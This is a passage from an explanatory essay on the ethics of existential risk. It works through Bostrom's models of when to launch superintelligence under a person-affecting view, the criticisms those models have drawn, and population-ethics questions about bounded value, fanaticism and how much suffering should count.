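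The number is far larger if minds can run on computers. A structure built around a star might perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and a human brain performs about $10^{17}$ or fewer, so each star could run $10^{25}$ minds. Each second of delay then loses about $10^{29}$ lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology faster, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only the earliest ones. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use the stars for one billion years, then raising the probability of ever reaching them by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, so even a tiny effect on the risk matters more.

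The size of the future population cancels out when we compare delay with extinction. If the supercluster had a thousandth as many stars, delay and extinction would each lose a thousandth as much value, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10 million years. The comparison depends on how long the future lasts and whether later years count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom thinks his conclusion survives "some degree" of discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the later they come, but the discount rate has to be tiny. At a rate of 3% a year, and with nearly all value coming after space settlement, raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of only about five months.

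The paper also has a short section on a person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which Bostrom compares in scale with poverty and disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that medical breakthroughs would let some of those people live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. If one of them would live a billion more years as a result, a 1% chance would give her an expected gain of 10 million years. She would want humanity to survive, but she would also care about speed, because the technology would have to arrive before she died.

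### Counting only people alive today

The 2026 paper turns this into a calculation about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A person-affecting view also counts future people who will exist whatever we choose, but in practice there are almost none. As Bostrom explained in 2003, almost any important decision changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different choices soon lead to entirely different people being born.

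The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, permanently. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so people would live for another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the probability of failure is $x$, launching raises life expectancy when

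$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which means that $x$ must be below $1 - 40/1400$, or about 97%. At a risk of 96%, for example, people could expect 56 years instead of 40.

Life after a successful launch might also be better. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after it, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the quality of a year of life. With a constant death rate $m$, people live for $1/m$ years on average, so a remaining life is worth $q/m$. Launching is then worth the risk if

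$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0 m_1}{q_1 m_0}$$

Doubling the quality of life raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%, but quality matters much more when the gain in years is small. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33% with no improvement in quality, 67% if life became twice as good and 93% if it became ten times as good.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because forgoing the launch isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day.

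The 97% limit holds only if existing people have no other way to get their 1,400 years. If they had a 10% chance of getting them from ordinary medical research, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the limit would fall to 87%. With a 50% chance, the limit would be 49%. Bostrom models a sharp fall in death rates before launch, which makes longer waits worthwhile, but he gives no probability for it.

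### When to launch

A government doesn't have to choose between launching now and never launching. It could wait while researchers reduce the risk, although some of the people it wants to help would die in the meantime. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls continuously at a rate $r$, the number of years an existing person can expect from a launch at time $t$ is

$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

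The first term is her expected years of life before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, times its chance of success, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

or immediately if it is already lower. At that point, the benefit of a little more safety just balances the danger of dying before the launch.

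If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, $p^*$ is about 19%. The initial risk affects only how long it takes to fall to $p^*$. The best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes results for many combinations of initial risk and progress, with and without discounting. Here are some of them.

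| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now |
| 50% | None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
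| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

Without discounting, very fast safety progress favours an early launch because researchers soon finish most of the work. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because people would die during a delay that hardly improves safety.

Discounting at 3% a year lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%, if the only alternative is never to launch. It shrinks the 40 years to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the reward for success is less than twice what people already have. A 50% risk that never improves therefore changes from "launch now" to "never launch". If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. The original 97% comes mostly from counting a year of life more than a thousand years from now as much as next year.

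Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it today, even with a small bonus for winning. Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion by letting value rise more slowly than the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years. With moderate risk aversion, the 6.7 years in the table becomes 8.4.

Bostrom also considers cases where safety progress is uneven. Once developers have a system capable enough to launch, researchers can test it directly, so the risk might fall very quickly for a few months and then more slowly. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year until the system exists. The best pause at that point is 1.3 years. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely. He says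 that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. For example, a badly designed pause might push work into secret military programmes or never end.

Existing people's interests also differ. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then by the formula someone with five years to live should launch as soon as the risk is below 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait. But if a life is complete at about seventy and more years add little, a later launch is better, because an early one risks the lives of the young for something the old hardly need. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people who find it attractive are picturing extra years of frailty and loneliness,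 which a successful launch is supposed to prevent.

### One decision under both definitions

Suppose a government can launch now with a 20% risk of extinction, or wait ten years and launch with a 15% risk.

For existing people, launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years each. If the government waits, each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year, and so about a 78% chance of living until the launch. Including the 8.8 years she can expect to live before it, waiting gives her

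$$8.8 + 0.779 \times 0.85 \times 1400 \approx 936$$

years. Launching now is better by 184 years.

On the total view, we can give a successful future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Waiting then has the higher expected value, 0.85 compared with 0.80. Waiting loses ten years out of a billion, which reduces the 0.85 by about one part in a hundred million.

The verdict also depends on assumptions other than whose lives count. The numbers in the table below are comparable only within a row, and the last row assumes that nearly all value comes after the launch.

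| What counts | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people's years of life, with 1,400 after success | 1,120 | 936 |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| Existing people's years of life, with 60 after success | 48.0 | 48.6 |
| Total view | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Total view, discounted at 3% a year | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Someone who counts only existing people should wait if success would add just 20 years to their lives, though waiting is only slightly better than launching. Someone who holds the total view, which counts everyone, should launch if she discounts the future at 3% a year. The total view favours waiting only when it gives people in the distant future the same weight as people who live soon.

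In the first row, no amount of safety work could make the ten-year wait worthwhile, because 22% of people would die before the launch, while the risk of launching now is only 20%. Even if the work removed the risk completely, waiting would give only 1,099 years.

But that 22% is much too high. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), which is less than 1% of the population. A death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average number of remaining years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will probably live for decades. If 8% of them died in the next ten years, waiting would give about 1,104 years, almost as many as launching now. If those ten years also cut the risk to 13% instead of 15%, waiting would be better, at about 1,130 years. The same problem affects the delays in Bostrom's tables. For an initial risk of 20%,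 his formula gives a delay of more than eight years, rather than eight months, if the death rate is 1% a year. So people who care only about the living probably have reason to be more patient than his simpler models suggest.

Even on the total view, launching now would be better if waiting had more than about a 6% chance of leading to another existential catastrophe or a permanent ban.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of a launch against the other dangers that humanity faces while it waits. He finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. To see how large the gap can be, suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year and that the risk of launching is 20%, falling by 10% a year. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, we should wait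 about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%. Bostrom's formula for existing people gives eight months and 19%. (Economists have built more elaborate models of the same trade-off.)

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of doom could instead stand for the fraction of people a launch is expected to kill. One reader of the paper gave the example of a launch that would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years. That averages 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years for each person alive today, more than the 40 they would expect without a launch. The simple model therefore favours this launch, just as it favours one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

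Most people would find such a trade horrifying. The reader argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations. Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, who could have descendants, but extinction would leave nobody.

Bostrom replied that he didn't mean to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level, and he built the later models partly to include what it leaves out. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. Random killing would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians consider bad in itself.

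The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die could help defend a government that merely declines to ban the technology, but it does much less to defend a company that switches on a system it expects to kill everyone. The appeal to equality is awkward because a disaster that kills everyone is perfectly equal, yet hardly anyone would prefer it to one with 240 million survivors. The objection also applies beyond the simplest model. If the best time to launch is when the risk is 19%, launching then is equivalent to the certain death of about 1.5 billion people.

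Another reader imagined earlier generations reasoning in the same way. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had found an elixir with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing everyone. Drinking it would have given them 56 expected years (0.04 × 1,400), more than the 40 they had left on average. But if they had drunk it, almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. This seems the most serious problem for a view that counts only existing people, because the model gives no weight to the loss of everyone born since then.

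### What people want besides more years

Existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. As several readers pointed out, they also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue and the world to remain one they can understand.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does discuss concern for family. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young woman might want an earlier one for her parents' sake, and Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out. In his replies, he says that wanting the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk. In a note introducing the paper's online version, he says he set that analysis aside and might never do it.

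But some people alive now want humanity to continue. A person-affecting view that counts how well their lives fulfil their aims would have to include that aim, even if it gave no weight to future people themselves.

Even a modest concern for later generations would change the timing a great deal. Suppose existing people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the initial risk were 20% and fell by 10% a year, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. One reader did a similar calculation and concluded that Bostrom's results depend heavily on people caring only about those now alive.

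It is hard to say how strong this concern is. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally. He points out that they spend far more on present needs than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to their successors. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. The critic is right that Bostrom's model needs people to be indifferent to extinction in this way, and government budgets don't show that they are.

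In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström thinks that people's actual preferences are nothing like those in the model. He expects that an average person would think you were mad if you asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Launching the AI against people's wishes, on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want, would be paternalism, and Häggström won't accept paternalism that comes with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

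Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, because that would amount to a permanent ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. When another reader complained that the analysis ignored the patient's wishes about the surgery, Bostrom had answered that one can work out the trade-offs to inform a decision without settling who should make it.

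That answer seems fair within its limits. Consent concerns who may gamble with other people's lives, and a value function for outcomes doesn't settle that question. But the demand for consent doesn't clearly favour waiting. If the launch would have succeeded, a ten-year delay lets hundreds of millions of people die who could have been saved, and they might not have agreed to wait.

### One part of a fuller view

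Häggström, who admires Bostrom's earlier work, finds it infuriating that Bostrom can disown the paper's conclusions because it considers only existing people. If anyone objects that an early launch would be reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this calculation now and leaving the impersonal one for later.

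Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He offers it as one component of a more plausible view, or as one group of delegates in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly that represents several moral theories. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one part at a time. He took the same approach to the impersonal perspective in earlier papers, and philosophers often explore the consequences of a theory they don't fully accept. He conceded, however, that people might quote the paper as a general argument for speed.

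This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of how he presents it. Bostrom states the limits of his analysis near the beginning and again in the conclusion, yet he writes without qualification that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. On the total view the analogy is bad, because a patient who refuses surgery will die anyway, whereas humanity can outlive all of its present members.

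How much the person-affecting component changes the final answer depends on how one combines it with the others. Adding up years of life would make it almost irrelevant. In the launch-or-wait example, 8 billion people would each lose 184 expected years by waiting, or about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ years altogether. If humanity's future on Earth contains $10^{18}$ years of life, as in Bostrom's 2013 calculation, cutting the risk by five percentage points saves $5 \times 10^{16}$ expected years. Launching now would be better only if a year of a future person's life counted for less than about a thirty-thousandth as much as a year of ours. A moral parliament could give existing people more influence than that, because its delegates might bargain instead of adding up life-years.

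### Average, critical-level and asymmetric views

Besides the total view and the strict person-affecting view, other views count future people but differ on how bad it would be if those people never existed.

On the average view, extinction is bad if future people would have better lives on average than people have had so far. Suppose $10^{11}$ people have lived, with an average welfare of 5, and another $10^{16}$ would live with an average of 8. Survival would raise the overall average to almost exactly 8, so extinction would leave it 3 units lower. With only $10^{12}$ future people, the average would still reach about 7.7. The loss is nearly as great with a future population ten thousand times smaller, so the average view doesn't support arguments that rely on the size of the future. If future people would have an average welfare of 4, extinction would be better on this view because their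 lives would lower the average, even if those lives were well worth living.

On critical-level views, the number of people still matters, so extinction is an enormous loss if future people would live well above the critical level. If enough people would live below it, extinction would be better than survival. If the view uses a critical range instead of a single level, it may be impossible to rank the two.

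An asymmetric view treats creating a miserable life as bad but doesn't treat creating a happy one as good. Many people find this natural, since we seem to have a reason not to have a child who would suffer terribly but no comparable reason to have one who would be happy.

In its strictest form, this view can favour extinction even when nearly everyone would be happy. Suppose again that extinction would cost people alive today $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ units of welfare in total. If one in a million of the $10^{16}$ future people had a welfare of −10, their suffering would add up to $-10^{11}$, and survival would still be better. If one in a hundred thousand did, the total would be $-10^{12}$, and extinction would be better, however happy everyone else was.

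On a milder version, happy lives can make up for miserable ones but can never make the future better than no future. If future people would be happy on the whole, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people already alive. Anyone who holds this view and expects such a future has the same reason to launch early as someone who counts only existing people.

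## Is a larger future proportionally better, and how much does suffering count?

Even someone who counts everyone who will ever live has to decide whether a future with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Bostrom's calculation assumes that value is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the amount of good in the world. The main alternative is that value is bounded, meaning that more good always makes the world better, but by less and less, and total value never passes a fixed limit.

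### A certain utopia or a tiny chance of something larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with a choice between two prospects. One guarantees common-sense utopia, their world of a hundred billion free and happy people. The other gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise leads to extinction.

Common-sense utopia needs only one solar system, while humanity could in principle reach about $10^{22}$ stars. If value is linear and each star could support as much good as ours, the utopia is worth about $10^{-22}$ of a future that uses them all. A 0.001% chance of that future is worth $10^{-5}$, which is $10^{17}$ times as much. (The value of 0.0001 that Moorhouse and MacAskill give the utopia on a linear view is only an illustration. If it were accurate, the utopia would be the better option.)

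Bounded value reverses the answer. Let $x$ be the amount of good in the world, measured in common-sense utopias, and suppose its value is

$$v(x) = \frac{4x}{4x+1}$$

One utopia is then worth 0.8, two are worth 0.89 and ten are worth 0.98, but no number of them is worth 1. The certain utopia beats the gamble, which has an expected value of 0.00001.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, think common sense favours the utopia even at much better odds. No future seems good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction when we could have common-sense utopia for certain. They describe bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function of this shape to the sum. It differs from the total view only in how it ranks gambles.

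### Fanaticism and timidity

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each swap seems a clear improvement. But after 50,000 swaps, you have given up a certain year of life for less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of getting $10^{50{,}000}$ years.

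If the value of extra years is linear, you should accept every swap, because each one multiplies your expected years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, calls this willingness fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if, for any modest good and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the modest good for certain.

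In Wilkinson's moral example, a donor has $2,000. The money could certainly save one person from malaria. It could also pay for research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, with perhaps one chance in $10^{100}$ of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research, and would still favour it if the money could save a billion people.

Bounded value avoids fanaticism because the value of a prize can't exceed a fixed limit. Here are the devil's first few tickets, with the function above applied to years of life.

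| Swaps accepted | Years | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.9746 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.9968 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.9960 |

It is best to stop after the third swap. No length of life would justify the fourth, since a 99.6% chance of anything is worth at most 0.9960. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and find it hard to accept too. It seems far too cautious to refuse a drop of a tenth of a percentage point in your chances however much you stand to gain. They prove that every theory is fanatical, is timid, or denies that "better than" is transitive. For someone who maximises expected value, the choice between fanaticism and timidity depends entirely on whether value has an upper bound.

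Wilkinson chooses fanaticism. He argues that our horror at it is weak evidence, because people handle small probabilities so badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings do weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they also cast doubt on the feeling that a 0.1% drop in probability hardly matters, which is what makes the devil's offers attractive. (Unbounded value has another problem, which is that some prospects have no expected value at all.)

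### What the rest of the universe has to do with it

Wilkinson's stronger argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept that what they should do depends on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt. If the value of the whole universe has a limit, the value of adding something good depends on how much good the universe already contains.

Suppose a government can either create one common-sense utopia for certain or take a 10% chance of creating a hundred. The table shows how much value each option adds to the universe under the bounded function above.

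| Good elsewhere in the universe | Certain utopia | 10% chance of a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| As much as in 1,000 utopias | 0.00000025 | 0.0000023 |

The certain utopia is better if the rest of the universe is empty, but the gamble is better if thriving civilisations exist elsewhere. It seems absurd that the answer should depend on those civilisations, since neither option affects them and the government may never learn that they exist. Linear value avoids this because it is separable, meaning each part of the universe contributes to the total independently of the others.

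The second row also shows that a bound on the value of the universe might make little difference in practice. The gamble adds about nine times as much value as the certain utopia, compared with exactly ten times on a linear view. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. By Tarsney and Thomas's figures, the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If the rest is as full of good things as our part could be, everything humanity might do would change the total by less than 1%. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that someone with this kind of bounded view should act almost as if value were linear. She would then have to choose the 0.001% chance of a near-best future over common-sense utopia, although avoiding such gambles was a large part of the reason for bounding value.

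This argument requires much more confidence about the rest of the universe than it seems to. Suppose the government is 99% sure that the rest of the universe contains 1,000 utopias' worth of good, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains nothing. The certain utopia then has an expected value of about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the gamble about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The certain utopia is worth about eight times as much because, on a bounded view, our choices matter far more if we are alone. With these numbers, any chance of an empty universe above about three in a million is enough to favour the certain utopia. Nobody can be that sure about alien life, so the bound probably still affects what we should do, at least if value levels off as quickly as it does here.

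### The average view in a crowded universe

Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result about non-additive views, which don't treat the value of a world as a sum of separate contributions from each life. If enough people or animals exist whatever we do, then even on the average view, the simplest of these, the size of the future matters more than it seemed to.

Call these the background population, and let there be $N$ of them with average welfare $z$. If we add $n$ people with average welfare $a$, the overall average changes by

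$$\frac{n(a - z)}{N + n}$$

When $n$ is much larger than $N$, this is close to $a - z$, and adding more people makes hardly any difference. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, it is close to $n(a - z)/N$, so twice as many people make twice the difference. The average view then behaves like a critical-level view whose level is $z$. Tarsney and Thomas show that many egalitarian theories also come to resemble additive ones when the background is large.

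The background population could be very large even without aliens. About $10^{11}$ humans have ever lived, but Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least $5 \times 10^{20}$ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. If humanity keeps its present size until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, there will be about $10^{17}$ future people.

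To see how this affects the importance of extinction, they suppose that ten billion people are alive now with a welfare of 1, that $10^{17}$ future people would have a welfare of 2, and that the risk of catastrophe is 50%. They assume an average welfare of zero for the background, since most wild animals die very young. The table applies their results to Bostrom's $10^{-8}$ reduction in risk.

| View | Background population | Share of its welfare the present generation should give up |
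|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.000002% |
| Average | $10^{13}$ | 0.004% |
| Average | $10^{20}$ | 20% |
| Total | Any size | 20% |

The figure of $10^{13}$ is cautious because it counts only mammals and gives them less weight for shorter lives and smaller brains. Even so, the cut in risk justifies a sacrifice 2,000 times as large as it would with no background population. This result is more robust than the one about bounded value because past animals certainly existed, whether or not anyone exists elsewhere in the universe.

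A large background population doesn't always strengthen the case for human survival. If it consisted mostly of aliens whose lives were better than those of future humans, our survival would lower average welfare, and a larger human future would lower it further.

A defender of the average view could avoid all this by averaging only over lives that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who follow this rule can end up working against each other. Suppose two people choose in turn who will exist, and each considers only lives from their own choice onward. The first can create someone with a welfare of 0, who will die before the second choice, or someone with a welfare of −1, who will live after it. The second can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6.

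If the first chooser creates the person at 0, the second ignores that life and picks the one person at 6, so the average from the first chooser's standpoint is 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second picks the three people at 5, because a larger group dilutes the bad life more, and the average is 3.5. So the first creates someone with a bad life to influence the second, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

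### A limit on the difference humanity makes

One could instead limit how much value humanity can add to the universe, rather than the value of the whole universe. What happened in Egypt or in other galaxies would then not affect our choices. The limit has to be low enough for our choices to bring us near it, since otherwise value would again be almost linear in practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such views can favour a prospect that is plainly worse for the universe, which is a serious flaw. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain no good or 10 utopias' worth of good. One policy would add 10 more in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Another would add 21 if the rest contains no good and 1 if it contains 10, for a total of 21 or 11.

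The second policy gives an even chance of 11 or 21, which is clearly better than the first policy's even chance of 10 or 20. But if we apply the bounded function only to what humanity adds, the first policy is worth 0.98 and the second about 0.89, the average of 0.99 and 0.8. The first policy therefore ranks higher because humanity reliably makes a large difference under it, even though the universe would be better off with the second.

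### Adding up goods and bads

Nearly every future will contain both good and bad things, and a bounded view has to combine them. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the bounded function to the difference, giving $v(g - b)$ for $g$ units of good and $b$ units of bad. Separate aggregation applies the function to each and adds the two values, giving $v(g) + v(-b)$. If goods and bads count equally, so that $v(-b) = -v(b)$, the function used above gives these values.

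| Units of good | Units of bad | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| About $10^{22}$ | 1 | Almost 1 | 0.2 |

The last row is Moorhouse and MacAskill's most striking case, a civilisation that has spread to $10^{22}$ stars and devotes one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources to bad things, or one star's worth in total. If goods and bads are aggregated separately, those bads are as far below zero as common-sense utopia is above it, which cancels 80% of the value of everything else. A world with $400 trillion of wealth that devoted the same share to bad things would spend four millionths of a cent on them.

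Separate aggregation also means that growth can make the future worse. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.8, and one part in a million of it is bad, which hardly affects that value. If a million stars each had an identical society, the goods would be worth almost 1, but the bads would add up to a full star's worth and subtract 0.8. The future would be worth about 0.2, even though each society is as good as before.

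Joint aggregation is more forgiving, but it also has an odd result. A future might contain a million galaxies of misery, enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly, and a common-sense utopia around a single star. Joint aggregation values this future at 0.8, but without that star the future's value would be 0, the same as extinction. It's hard to believe that one star could matter so much in a universe with a million galaxies of misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, though neither method looks convincing when the numbers are this large.

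### Is there a limit to how bad things can get?

Treating goods and bads symmetrically puts a lower limit on value as well as an upper one. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a lower limit with a case they call common-sense infernotopia, in which a huge number of beings fill the solar system and spend very long lives in excruciating suffering. Suppose this is about to happen, and a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or create ten times as many victims.

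If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. On the bounded function, the smaller hell is worth −0.8 and the larger one −0.98, so we should use it even if the chance of the larger hell is as high as 81%, which seems reckless. However bad a hell is, it seems we could always make it twice as bad by making it larger. In a world close to a lower limit, any amount of further torture would hardly make things worse, so separate aggregation could accept that torture in exchange for a few small pleasures.

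Beckstead and Thomas are similarly sceptical of lower limits, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. But keeping the upper limit while dropping the lower one has a drastic consequence. If common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible value of 1, and a hell that filled every star we could reach had a value of $-10^{22}$, then the expected value of survival can't exceed

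$$1 - 10^{22} \times q$$

where $q$ is the probability of that hell. Survival would be bad in expectation if $q$ were greater than one in $10^{22}$, and nobody could rule out a probability that small. The upper limit stops tiny chances of vast gains from deciding everything, but tiny chances of vast losses can still do so. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt such views, rather than as a reason to welcome extinction.

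### When is survival better than extinction?

Linear views don't have this particular imbalance, but they still need an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Suppose that survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future with 100 units of happiness, and a 10% chance of leading to one with 100 units of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts $k$ times as much as a unit of happiness, the expected value of survival is

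$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 100 \times k = 90 - 10k$$

| Weight on suffering ($k$) | Expected value of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 |
| 100 | −910 |

After allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With the probabilities in this example, survival is clearly good if the weight is 4 and slightly bad if it is 10. Making the future a trillion times larger would multiply every figure in the table by a trillion without changing any of the signs.

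People may disagree about $k$ partly because it's hard to say when a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness are the same size. MacAskill and Assadi offer an evolutionary explanation for why it's much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes by being killed, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time, so pain evolved to be more intense than joy. Minds with a different history might have joys as intense as our worst pains. That would improve the prospects for a happy future, although someone could still think that the worst pains matter more than equally intense joys.

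Arguments for reducing existential risk usually assume that the future will be good on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025) examines what follows if we don't know this. Arguments about extinction rely on average welfare over a hundred million years or more, and existing forecasts give little help over that period. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years out, and projections of climate and population stop after roughly a century.

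Kruus argues that if we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, every possible utopia has an equally likely dystopia as its counterpart, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth only what it does for people alive today. Kruus applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe. The original estimate counted $10^{16}$ years of life at stake. Counting only 50 years for each of the 8 billion people now alive leaves $4 \times 10^{11}$, which makes each year of life 25,000 times as expensive to save. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The proposal looked cheaper than that on all but one of its original estimates, but with the smaller count it looks more expensive on all but one.

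However, a very small amount of optimism restores the original conclusion. Kruus models a range of futures, from one in which everyone has a good life to one in which everyone has a bad life. If the chance that good lives will outnumber bad ones is just 50.1%, the proposal is again cheaper than the charities on most estimates, because the future is so large. The extra 0.1 percentage points give an expected gain of about one thousandth of $10^{16}$ years, or $10^{13}$, which is 25 times the years of life at stake for people alive now.

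That threshold assumes that one good life cancels out one bad life. Among the futures in Kruus's model where good lives outnumber bad ones, about 75% of lives are good on average and 25% are bad. If a bad life counts four times as much as a good one, the average value of these futures is 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 per life. The expected value of survival would then be negative even if we were certain that good lives would outnumber bad ones. It would also be negative under complete ignorance, because each dystopia would be worse than its matching utopia was good. So the case for preventing extinction can hold under a great deal of uncertainty about the future, but it's much more sensitive to the weight given to suffering.

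People who expect the future to be good often point to past progress. Life expectancy has risen, far fewer children die of infectious diseases, and the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people have gradually extended moral concern from their own tribe to all of humanity. This is some evidence, but it covers a few centuries at most. It also leaves out farmed animals, whose suffering Moorhouse and MacAskill think may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

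A better reply is that people usually want good things to happen. MacAskill and Assadi expect some people in the future to try to produce as much good as they can, and far fewer to try to produce as much bad. This argument doesn't depend on predicting the details of society in a million years, and it undermines the idea that every utopia has an equally likely dystopia. It's less reassuring about suffering that nobody intends. Factory farming makes animals suffer even though that was not its purpose, and a future society might treat digital minds just as carelessly.

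Optimists can also point out that few people seem to have lives so bad that they would have been better off never existing. Kruus replies that most future beings might not be human, and that many researchers think wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. But wild animals could go on suffering without us, so their suffering doesn't clearly count in favour of human extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that humans may improve animal welfare overall by reducing the number of wild animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly note that if we died out, aliens might settle our part of the universe and do worse with it. In either case, a future with humans could have negative value and still be better than one without us.

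## Can the expected value of the future fail to exist?

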